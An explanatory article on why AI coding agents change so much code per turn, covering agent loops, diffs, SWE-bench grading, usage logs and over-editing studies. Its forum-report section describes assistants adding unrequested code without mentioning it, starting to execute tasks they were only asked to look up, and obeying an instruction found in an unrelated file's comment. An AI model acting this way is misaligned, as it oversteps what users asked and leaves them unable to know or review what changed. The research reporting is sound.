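# Why AI coding assistants change so much code at once, and how developers keep track of it

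## What a coding assistant does in one turn

A coding assistant is an AI model, together with its software, that reads and edits a user's code on request. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Early assistants mostly suggested the next few lines in the open file. Current ones can search a whole project, edit many files, run commands and test the result before they reply. An assistant that takes many such steps by itself is usually called an agent. A one-sentence request can therefore change a dozen files, and developers report that they can no longer say what changed in their code or why.

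Whether a change is too big depends on the request. Suppose a developer wants to rename a setting that nine files use from `timeout` to `request_timeout`. All nine files have to change together, because any file that kept the old name would refer to a setting that no longer exists. Now suppose a function that lists a document's page numbers leaves out the last page. This is an off-by-one error, a common mistake in which a count stops one short or runs one over, and changing one line fixes it.

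### From request to reply

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines a turn, for OpenAI's assistant, as everything that happens between a user's message and the assistant's reply. Suppose the developer types "The page list leaves out the last page, please fix it." The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open or edit the developer's files itself. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does that work. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the commands the model writes, enforces permissions and displays the results.

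The harness starts by assembling a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the working folder and, finally, the developer's sentence. The model responds with a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "search the project for `page_numbers`". The harness runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Later calls might open the file, replace some of its text and then run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt and the model can try again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I corrected the page range."

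Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests. The assistant runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code, and runs the tests again. Bolin says a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. After the turn, the user checks the work by hand and writes the next prompt, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*.

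The model edits the files while the turn is still running. It then describes the edits in a closing message, and the loop ends with that message even if it omits some of them. Whether the user sees an edit beforehand depends on the harness. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each file edit, but recent versions start terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

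*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of real turns, using logs that open-source developers agreed to publish. Its dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Another 14.7% read files, and 14.0% edited existing files. The share that changed files is at least 14.0%, because some shell commands also do so. Turns typically began with reading and searching, then moved on to edits and builds. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so turns inside companies may look different.

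### Diffs, commits, pull requests and review

The closing message can leave things out, but a diff cannot, at least for the files it compares. A diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions of the code. Here is the repair of the page list, in the programming language Python:

```diff
 def page_numbers(last_page):
     pages = []
-    for n in range(1, last_page):
+    for n in range(1, last_page + 1):
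         pages.append(n)
```

A minus sign in the left-hand column marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. Lines that begin with a space are the same in both versions and show where the change is. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so for a ten-page document the old line counted from 1 to 9 and the new one counts from 1 to 10. The format has no sign for an altered line, so changing even one character shows up as one line removed and one added. A one-line fix can therefore count as two changed lines.

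Real diffs include a little more. The widely used GNU diff program shows three lines of unchanged context by default, according to *Unified Format* in GNU's manual. It prints line numbers between pairs of @ signs above each region of change, called a hunk, and starts each file's section with a two-line header naming the old and new versions. The diff for the renamed setting would have nine such sections, each with the same small substitution.

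A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history, with a short message about its purpose. Most projects keep this history with a program called git, which can compare any two commits or restore an old one. A developer may commit after one turn or after ten, and may edit the code by hand in between, so one commit can mix the results of several requests with the developer's own edits. Baumann and colleagues could match a session unambiguously to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases.

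A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another, usually the version the whole team shares. It puts the description, commits, results of automatic checks and full diff in one place, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. The changes don't reach the shared code until someone merges the pull request.

Code review is the step before that merge. A colleague reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for another version. Review catches bugs and means that at least two people have some idea of what the code does. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers favoured small, focused changes and took longer to review large ones. When an assistant has written the code, the developer who typed the request is its first reviewer, and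 on a one-person project the only one.

### How a benchmark grades the result

Most of what researchers know about assistants' changes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Many are modeled on *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the projects had merged, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each developer's fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

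The assistant gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grader then applies the assistant's changes and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check the repair. For the page list, one might check that a three-page document yields 1, 2 and 3. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the changes and must still pass, so they catch damage elsewhere. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A model's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

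In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Goel and colleagues report scores between 64.0% and 89.4% for 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

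The grade does not depend on how much code changes. The developers' own fixes in SWE-bench averaged 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files, but a model's fix can be any size. An assistant that repairs the page list in one line gets the same grade as one that rewrites the whole file to do it, provided all the tests pass.

### From grade to training signal

The same pass-or-fail result can train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number as its reward, and undergoes an adjustment that makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call a reward for passing all the tests a standard recipe for coding agents, and write it as a product:

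R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

Each o represents one of the task's m tests and equals 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0.

The reward means little on its own, so the training procedure has the model attempt the same issue several times and compares the attempts. By default, Xu and colleagues score each attempt as its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failing one scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Training then makes the text of passing attempts more likely and that of failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that issue.

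A plain reward of this kind applies to the whole attempt, from the searches to the last edit, so an unnecessary edit in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. But an unnecessary edit can also break a test and lose the attempt its reward, so training doesn't necessarily favour large changes. The method does work for its stated purpose. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a mid-sized open model solved in one attempt from 26.0% to 34.6%.

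Training can reward a coding model for more than passing tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also lists rewards for similarity to a reference answer and for more subjective qualities, which are scored by models trained on people's preferences. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes training on real coding tasks to produce code that matches human style and pull-request preferences, follows instructions precisely, and passes tests.

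### Four meanings of "too big"

A developer who calls a change too big may mean that it has many lines, that it does more than the task needed, that it includes something nobody asked for, or that it is hard to review. Depending on how the assistant answers the two requests, its change can have some of these problems without the others.

| What the assistant does | Many lines? | Unneeded parts? | Unrequested parts? | Hard to review? |
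|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the setting in all nine files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixes the page list and rewrites the working code around it in another style | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes the page list and adds a short test for the last page | No | Yes, for passing the task's tests | Yes | No |
| Fixes the page list and removes a line elsewhere that had been adding the missing page | No | No | Not in so many words | Quite possibly |

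The rename produces at least eighteen changed lines, nine removed and nine added, and the program breaks if any file is left out. A reviewer can still check it in a minute because every file has the same substitution.

To check which parts of a change are needed, Goel and colleagues undo one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. Their invented example is a repair to a date-reading function, made up of a type check, the actual fix, a renamed variable and a leftover logging line. Only the fix is needed. The change is small, but most of it is surplus, so it still counts as over-editing (changing more code than the task needs). The result depends on the tests, though. The new test for the last page is surplus by this standard, but many developers would be glad to have it.

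Scope overreach is a separate matter, and means doing work outside what the user asked for. In the last row of the table, a line elsewhere in the program had been adding the missing page. Once the function is fixed, that page appears twice unless that line is removed too. The developer never mentioned the line, but the repair requires removing it. OpenAI's audit found a real case of the same mismatch in a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers one bug, but the hidden tests check three because the original pull request fixed all three, so a model that fixed only the described bug would fail.

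How hard a change is to review depends mostly on what the reviewer has to know. To approve the one-line fix above, a reviewer must find out whether `last_page` holds the number of the last page or whether some caller has already added one to it. The diff does not show this, so the fix can take longer to check than the nine-file rename.

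## Whether assistants now change more per turn

Many developers believe that assistants change more code per request than they used to, and there is partial support for this in usage logs. At one company, the assistant's longest stretch of work between user messages roughly doubled during 2025. In a public dataset from 2026, agents wrote a growing share of the code that developers committed. But the large public studies don't report how many lines or files changed per turn over time, so the claim that a small, ordinary request now produces a bigger diff rests mostly on user reports.

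Users earlier complained that assistants wrote too little code. In late 2023, they often called OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo lazy because it would write part of a function and leave a comment telling them to fill in the rest. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version intended to complete coding tasks more thoroughly. Any growth since then in how much assistants change per turn is partly a response to those complaints.

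### The complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Some users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, soon complained on its forum that the model did far more than they asked, unlike the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the thread *3.7 Sonnet way too good, way too bad*, one user ranked the model among the best for code quality, but joked that a request to update an input field would also bring new types, a test route and mock data. Another had been editing a button when the assistant added a component that checked whether a server was healthy. The assistant did not mention the component, and removed it when the user asked about it. A third wrote that 3.7 kept correcting code style, which was unwelcome in an old project and had not happened with 3.5.

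*Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?* gives the most detailed account. The user's project contained leftover class names from Tailwind, a styling library that wasn't installed, so the names had no effect. The page already looked right, and the user asked the assistant only to delete the names. It deleted them but also wrote new styling rules to reproduce what Tailwind would have done, which spoiled the page. Another time, the user asked it to look up the day's tasks in a database, and it started carrying them out. The user felt that Claude 3.5 had struck the right balance between going ahead and holding back.

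In another thread, *Sonnet 3.5 > Sonnet 3.7*, a user described the assistant opening a related file and following an instruction in a comment there, although it had nothing to do with the request. The user could not tell whether Cursor or the model caused this.

Several people independently made the same comparison and gave specific examples, so something probably did change for them. The three threads don't establish how often it happened, because they hold only a couple of dozen posts, mostly from people annoyed enough to write one, and nobody in them ran the same request through both models and compared the diffs. Experiences also varied. One user wrote simple rules for 3.7 and saw no over-engineering, and another found it far tamer after Cursor's version 0.47.

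According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a test version of the new model could produce up to 128,000 tokens of output, over 15 times more than before, so the old limit must have been about 8,000. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, the limit rose from around 800 lines to almost 13,000.

The higher limit helps a model rewrite a very long file in one response, but it does not explain the complaints, because an edit to a button fits easily under either limit. The old limit also did not cap a whole turn, since an assistant could spread a large change over many responses. Still, customers clearly wanted large changes in one go. On the same page, an engineer at the telecoms company TELUS praises the model for "extensive refactors in a single turn" (a refactor restructures code without changing what it does).

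### What logs of real turns record

Testing the reports properly would require counting the lines and files changed per turn, for similar requests, at several dates. The closest published figures come from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which analysed 200,000 transcripts of the company's own staff using Claude Code, from February and August 2025. For each transcript, the researchers measured the longest run of tool calls without human input. The average length of that run rose from 9.8 calls to 21.2, while the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

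The assistant was doing more between messages, at least at its busiest. It is less clear how much more code it changed, because tool calls also include searches, file reads and test runs. In SWE-chat, the public dataset of logged sessions, about one call in six edits or creates a file. If the share was the same at Anthropic, which is a guess, the longest run went from one or two calls that changed files to three or four.

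Over those six months, the share of transcripts about building new features also rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A new feature usually takes more code than a bug fix, so the longer runs may just reflect bigger requests. We can't tell from them whether 3.7 or its successors did more than 3.5 would have done given the same request.

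Figures from outside the company show roughly how much assistants do per turn, but not whether that has changed over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and occasionally to more than 100 actions. The average number of actions is close to the roughly nine calls per prompt in SWE-chat. Both are averages over all turns, so neither is comparable to the 21.2 calls in the longest runs at Anthropic.

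The average also depends on the user's expertise. In typical sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words. In expert sessions, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was still associated with 9% more actions. A change in users' expertise over time could therefore produce a trend in actions per prompt even if the assistant had not changed.

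Researchers have followed the duration of turns more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Over several months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also steady. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, after the number of users had grown quickly.

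Baumann and colleagues found much the same in SWE-chat between January and September 2026. The median Claude Code turn stayed near 20 seconds, while the longest turns fluctuated and a few became very long.

A turn's duration is a poor measure of how much code it changes, though. A faster model can write more in the same 45 seconds, and slow tests can run for half an hour without any edits. Anthropic points out that faster models and subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them, so the median duration could stay flat even if both effects were large.

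### What SWE-chat can and cannot settle

The data in SWE-chat could provide a better answer. Developers join by installing an open-source tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session's transcript to a separate branch of their public project and links it to the commits that follow, recording which lines the person wrote and which the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues then replay the agent's edits in order, comparing each file before and after every edit. The same procedure could measure how many lines agents change per turn each month. The paper instead reports the share of committed code that agents wrote and the share of agent-written code that survived.

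Sessions fall into three groups based on the first of these. In 25.0% the person wrote all the committed code, in 33.9% the person and the agent shared the writing, and in 41.1% the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which the paper calls vibe coding. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

This is a large shift in who writes the code, but it doesn't measure how much code changes at once. A session counts as vibe coding if an agent fixes the page list by changing one line and the developer commits it untouched, but as shared if the agent writes 480 lines of a 500-line commit and the developer writes the rest. The trend is still relevant to the complaint, because a developer who wrote half the lines already knows something about them, while in a vibe-coding session every change may be new to the developer.

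The mix of projects also changed during the rise. Between the April and September releases of the dataset, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions dropped from 85% to 69%. Entire's own project supplies about 16% of all sessions. Some of the rise may come from new participants who already worked this way.

Estimating the size of turns from commits is also difficult because the share of agent-written lines that end up in a commit can change. That share was 44.3% in the April data and 59.4% in the September data, where agents rewrote some of the remaining lines themselves and people deleted or replaced the others. An agent that wrote 1,000 lines would have contributed about 443 committed lines at the April rate and 594 at the September rate, an increase of about a third without writing any more code.

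### Agents' pull requests beside people's

Pull requests are much easier to collect than sessions, and several papers from 2026 compare agents' pull requests with people's. These comparisons are little help in measuring a single turn, because a pull request, like a commit, can mix many turns with manual edits and shows only what was left at the end. They also don't show change over time. Even if agents' pull requests are larger than people's today, they could have been larger still a year ago.

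*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) draws on 391 projects in the programming language Java, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) on about 37,000 closed pull requests. Two more papers use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so their results are not fully independent: Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, and Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*

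Both AIDev papers express differences as Cliff's delta. Imagine drawing one agent's pull request and one person's at random. Then

δ = P(the agent's is larger) − P(the person's is larger)

A delta of 0 means neither side's pull requests tend to be larger, and 1 or −1 means one side's always are. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.3 means the agent's pull request is larger 65% of the time. Delta does not measure the difference in lines. The table gives the size of each delta and the side with the larger pull requests.

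| Paper | Pull requests (agents', people's) | Lines changed | Files changed | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | 18,375 and 95,759 | Median 93 and 52 (Java only) | Median 3 and 3 (Java only) | Median 2 and 2 |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | 31,268 and 6,135 | Median 90 and 88, no significant difference | Median 3 and 4 | Median 1 and 2 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 24,014 and 5,081 | People's larger, 0.32 | People's larger, 0.45 | People's larger, 0.54 |
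| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 and 2,275 | No significant difference | People's larger, 0.07 | Agents' larger, 0.06 |

The Java paper is the only one in which agents change clearly more lines. It also has some of the newest data, since 40% of its agent-supported pull requests date from the last two months it covers, so newer agents might make larger changes. But its projects are mostly small and young, with a median of three contributors, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied Python projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and collected data only up to November 2025. Any of these differences could explain the result.

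Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They matched equal numbers of merged pull requests by agents and people from the same project and period, which removes many differences between projects, and found almost no overall gap in lines changed. But the agents differed a good deal from one another. Claude's pull requests changed more lines than people's (delta 0.29), as did those of Devin, Cognition's agent (0.27). Copilot's changed fewer (−0.17), and Codex's and Cursor's were close to people's.

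Claude's pull requests were also the largest among the agents. Its deltas against the other agents ranged from 0.40 to 0.51, so a random pull request of Claude's would be larger than one of theirs roughly 70% to 75% of the time. This fits the forum complaints only loosely, since the collection held just 166 merged pull requests by Claude, and people may have given it bigger jobs. The researchers counted a pull request as Claude's if its text credited Claude as a co-author, and as Codex's or Copilot's if the branch name began with the tool's name. The co-author credit doesn't show how many turns the work took, and could be the same after one turn with Claude Code or thirty.

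Ogenrwot and Businge found the clearest differences in the number of commits and files touched, and people's pull requests were typically larger on both measures. But the paper's totals average about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one, probably because a small number of agent pull requests contain a great many commits. Typical and extreme cases would then show opposite trends, much as they do for the duration of turns.

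A single commit is often closer in size to a turn than a pull request is. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits on GitHub added more lines, in more files, than human ones, and that the largest commits were almost twice as common among them. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found a smaller gap in newer projects because commits labelled as human were larger there. Their median was 29 lines, against 10 in older projects. The researchers suspect that many of these commits came from agents that left no signature. If so, the same mislabelling probably affects the pull-request studies, and the true gap between agents and people is wider than the studies show.

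Two papers track the size of pull requests over time. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. The number of lines in agents' pull requests rose slightly over the first three parts and fell in the fourth, but all the differences were negligible. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 pull requests by people and agents from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In vLLM, the median pull request added 18 lines before AI tools became widespread and 19 in the most recent period. In SGLang, the median fell from 26 to 22. The median number of files changed stayed at two in both projects.

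Turns may still have grown despite those steady medians, because developers can split a big change into several pull requests to suit their reviewers. Over the same period, the rate of pull requests rose about 21-fold in vLLM and 18-fold in SGLang, partly because the two communities grew. A developer on a project like these could feel swamped by the number of changes, even if each is no bigger than before.

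## How much of a large change the task needs

A developer who makes a small request and gets back a 200-line diff would like to know how many of those lines were unnecessary. Researchers have measured this over-editing in two ways. One group planted bugs in working functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. Another removed pieces of finished changes one at a time to see whether the tests still passed.

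When fixing bugs in short functions, some leading models rewrote far more code than the fix needed. In whole projects, agents' changes were more than twice as large as developers', but much of the difference was tests, and most of the code was necessary.

### Planted bugs in short functions

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started from 400 Python problems that came with correct solutions and tests. They planted one or two small errors in each solution, such as `<=` in place of `<` or a range that runs one step too far, and kept the broken version only if it failed the tests. The functions average about ten lines. The known fix changes a single token (here a name, an operator or a punctuation mark) in half of the tasks, and it never changes more than two lines.

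Each model received the problem description, the broken function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It replied with a block of code. To measure how far the reply strayed from the smallest repair, the researchers calculated an excess edit distance:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted function, G is the known repair and M is the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count.

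Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/100, or 0.01. The model replaces that token and nine others and adds 50 tokens of input checks. Its version has 150 tokens and is 60 edits away from the broken one, so d(M, C) is 60/150, or 0.40. The excess is 0.40 − 0.01, or 0.39. An excess of zero means the model changed the function as much as the known repair did.

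Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting and scored only the repairs that passed. The average excess was 0.195. A preservation instruction, which asks the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, lowered it to 0.131. The models differed widely. With reasoning turned on, so that the model works through the problem in text before answering, GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of the functions with an average excess of 0.299. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more of them, 91.2%, with a lower excess of 0.075. For a model that only adds code to a 100-token function, those scores correspond to about 45 and about 9 added tokens.

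The most striking case is an off-by-one error, much like the one in the page list, that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted number types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, with GPT-5.4 at the top.

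Rewrites on that scale were also fairly rare. In a larger run, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs of 2,000 broken functions. About a third of the repairs were no bigger than the known fix, and about half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530 (6.5%) had an excess of 0.5 or more.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort those 530 repairs into five patterns of over-editing, and a repair could fit more than one.

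| Pattern | Share of the 530 | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Correcting one condition would have been enough, but the model added parsing and handling for several kinds of input |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | The model replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | The model saved processor measurements as a single list, where the original wrote one record per line |
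| Feature accretion | 23.6% | The model drew a richer plot, with extra lines, labels, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | The model added its own list of common words as a backup |

Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these, because another program that reads one record per line would now break, and the function's tests don't reveal it. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs itself, and without those, defensive generalization falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites rise to 69.7%. Five models that independently labelled a sample of repairs agreed well on four of the patterns, but only moderately on contract drift.

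Over-editing doesn't seem to mean that the bug was hard for the model to fix. Among the bug types that led to the most over-editing, the highest average excess, 0.353, was for wrong slice boundaries, which take one item too many or too few from a list. Yet models fixed 87.4% of these bugs, the highest rate in that group. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such a bug looks like evidence of a wider problem, so the model treats the code around it as unreliable too. Larger models didn't reliably over-edit less. In one family of open models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

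A good repair could also score high because it differs from the known one. To check, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Excluding ties, most of them found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. One annotator then examined 100 high-scoring repairs and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. The score therefore tracks what developers notice, but a high score doesn't always mean that a repair is excessive.

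The setting may encourage bigger answers than everyday work would. The instruction to "fix and complete" the function could suggest that something is missing. When a model writes out the whole function anyway, rewriting it also takes little extra effort, whereas an agent can replace one line in a file.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses a different measure and finds a similar gap between models. The researchers planted one to four single-line bugs in each program and calculated what share of the edited lines the repair needed, allowing up to two spare lines per bug. They told every model to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but only 39.7% of its edited lines were necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 75.7%, and 71.8% of its edited lines were necessary. These results somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers had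 first removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly.

On a sample of 500 programs, Claude Code could run the tests and see any errors, but still only about half of its edits were necessary. A second set of 484 programs, nearly half of them from real projects, has longer bugs. On this set, 77.8% of Opus 4.7's edits were necessary, compared with 60.9% of GPT-5.5's, so the difference between these two models is not limited to one-token bugs.

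### Comparing agents' changes with developers'

Nobody knows the smallest possible fix for a real task in a large project, so the obvious substitute is the fix the project's developers made. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches (sets of changes to the code) from 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed 121.78% more.

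This figure is a poor estimate of over-editing because Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios for each task, so a few tiny fixes can dominate the result. If a developer changed two lines and the agent changed 20, that task enters the average as 900% more. Some systems also leave behind tests and scripts that they wrote to reproduce the bug. The most extreme system changed over 15,000% more lines than the developers, and it left such files in 320 of its 341 successful patches. Leftover files don't explain all of the difference, though, because a system called Trae left none and its patches were still 98% larger on average.

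Goel and colleagues found nearly the same ratio in newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. They studied 7,660 successful changes by 18 models, all working in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

The 2.33 ratio is inflated, however, because it includes the tests the agents wrote but not the developers' tests. When Goel and colleagues left out test files, the ratio fell to 1.09. When they counted only code, without documentation, comments or formatting, it was 0.86, so the median model wrote slightly less code than the developers on these tasks.

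### Removing one block at a time

Even a patch of the same size as the developers' could be full of unnecessary code. That is why Goel and colleagues undo each block, a run of changed lines in one file, and rerun the tests. The result is a score called necessity precision:

necessity precision = blocks whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all blocks

In an invented example, a change has ten blocks: six of code, three of tests and one of documentation. The researchers undo the code blocks one by one, and a test fails for five of the six. The necessity precision for code is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Undoing the documentation doesn't affect the test results, and neither does undoing the agent's own tests, because SWE-bench puts its official test files in place before grading. The necessity precision over all ten blocks is therefore only 5/10, or 0.50.

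The real averages on SWE-bench Verified show the same split. On average, passing a task's tests took fewer than half of the blocks in a change (a score of 0.472) but almost nine-tenths of the code blocks (0.887).

Goel and colleagues define extra edits as all the blocks in an agent's change that the task's tests did not need, including the agent's own edits to tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% were tests. The DeepSWE tasks require whole features, and a change there had about 28 blocks on average, against four or five on SWE-bench Verified. So tests made up most of the extra edits on the smaller tasks, but not in general.

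The tests that agents add take time to read, but some are useful, and a reviewer may well want them. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had changed. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

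On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded. This average gives every change equal weight, whether it has one block or twenty. More than half of the agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified had a single code block, and these automatically score a perfect 1 because removing the only block brings back the original bug. When the blocks from all the changes are pooled, 3,987 of about 15,200 were unneeded, or 26%. The 11% figure describes a typical small fix, while the 26% figure is closer to what a developer would find after reading a lot of agents' code.

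On DeepSWE, about 20% of the code blocks in the average change were unneeded, or roughly four blocks per change, compared with 0.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Part of this increase probably comes from the tests rather than the agents. Tests for a big feature rarely exercise every part of it, and developers' own changes scored no better on DeepSWE.

Most of the unneeded blocks change how the program behaves, so a reviewer can't skip them just because the tests pass without them. For 3,559 of these blocks on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers ran the scripts with and without the block. In 89% of cases the program behaved differently, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the tests. The other 11%, such as a check that repeats an earlier one, made no difference on any script.

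### Where the unneeded code comes from

A plausible guess is that unneeded code is left over from an agent's earlier steps. For example, an agent might add a logging line to see what is going wrong, or try an idea that fails, and not remove the code afterwards. Goel and colleagues expected this to be a major source of unneeded code, and registered the hypothesis before the main study. To test it, they used the record of each agent's steps to trace blocks of code to the last step that touched them. GPT-6.1 Sol then labelled the steps as debugging, fixing, revising or cleaning up.

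The hypothesis was wrong for code. Steps in which the agent wrote its intended fix produced 83% of the unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, and steps that revised the fix produced another 11%. Debugging steps produced only 154 of the 3,987 blocks, or about 4%. Debugging steps left many unneeded blocks overall, but nearly all were tests written before the fix. The pattern was similar on DeepSWE, where fixing produced 72% of the unneeded code and revising produced 22%.

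The method could undercount debugging somewhat. If an agent adds a check while debugging and later adjusts it as part of the fix, the method counts it as part of the fix. A second AI model agreed with the labels on 84.4% of the steps it reviewed, and no person checked the labels. But the gap between 4% and 83% is too large for such errors to explain easily. Most of the unneeded code was already in place when the agent's own tests first passed, so it doesn't come mainly from agents that keep working after the task is done.

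This fits the patterns in the single functions, where the most common kind of over-editing was defensive code for cases that nobody had raised. A model would naturally write such code while writing the repair. This also means the unneeded parts look deliberate. A developer can spot a stray logging line at a glance, but must understand the fix to decide whether an extra check belongs in it.

### Do agents over-edit more than developers?

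Developers also write code that the tests don't need. Goel and colleagues took the developers' patches apart in the same way and found an average code score of 0.864 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the agents' 0.887. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers scored almost the same, at 0.797 and 0.785.

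Incomplete tests could easily explain a lead of 2.3 percentage points. A developer may fix a bug for five kinds of input but write a test for only three, which makes the code for the other two look unneeded. The researchers therefore also ran each of the scripts described above on the agent's full change, the change without the block, and the developers' version. If the developers' version behaved like the full change, the block now counted as needed, even though no test covered it.

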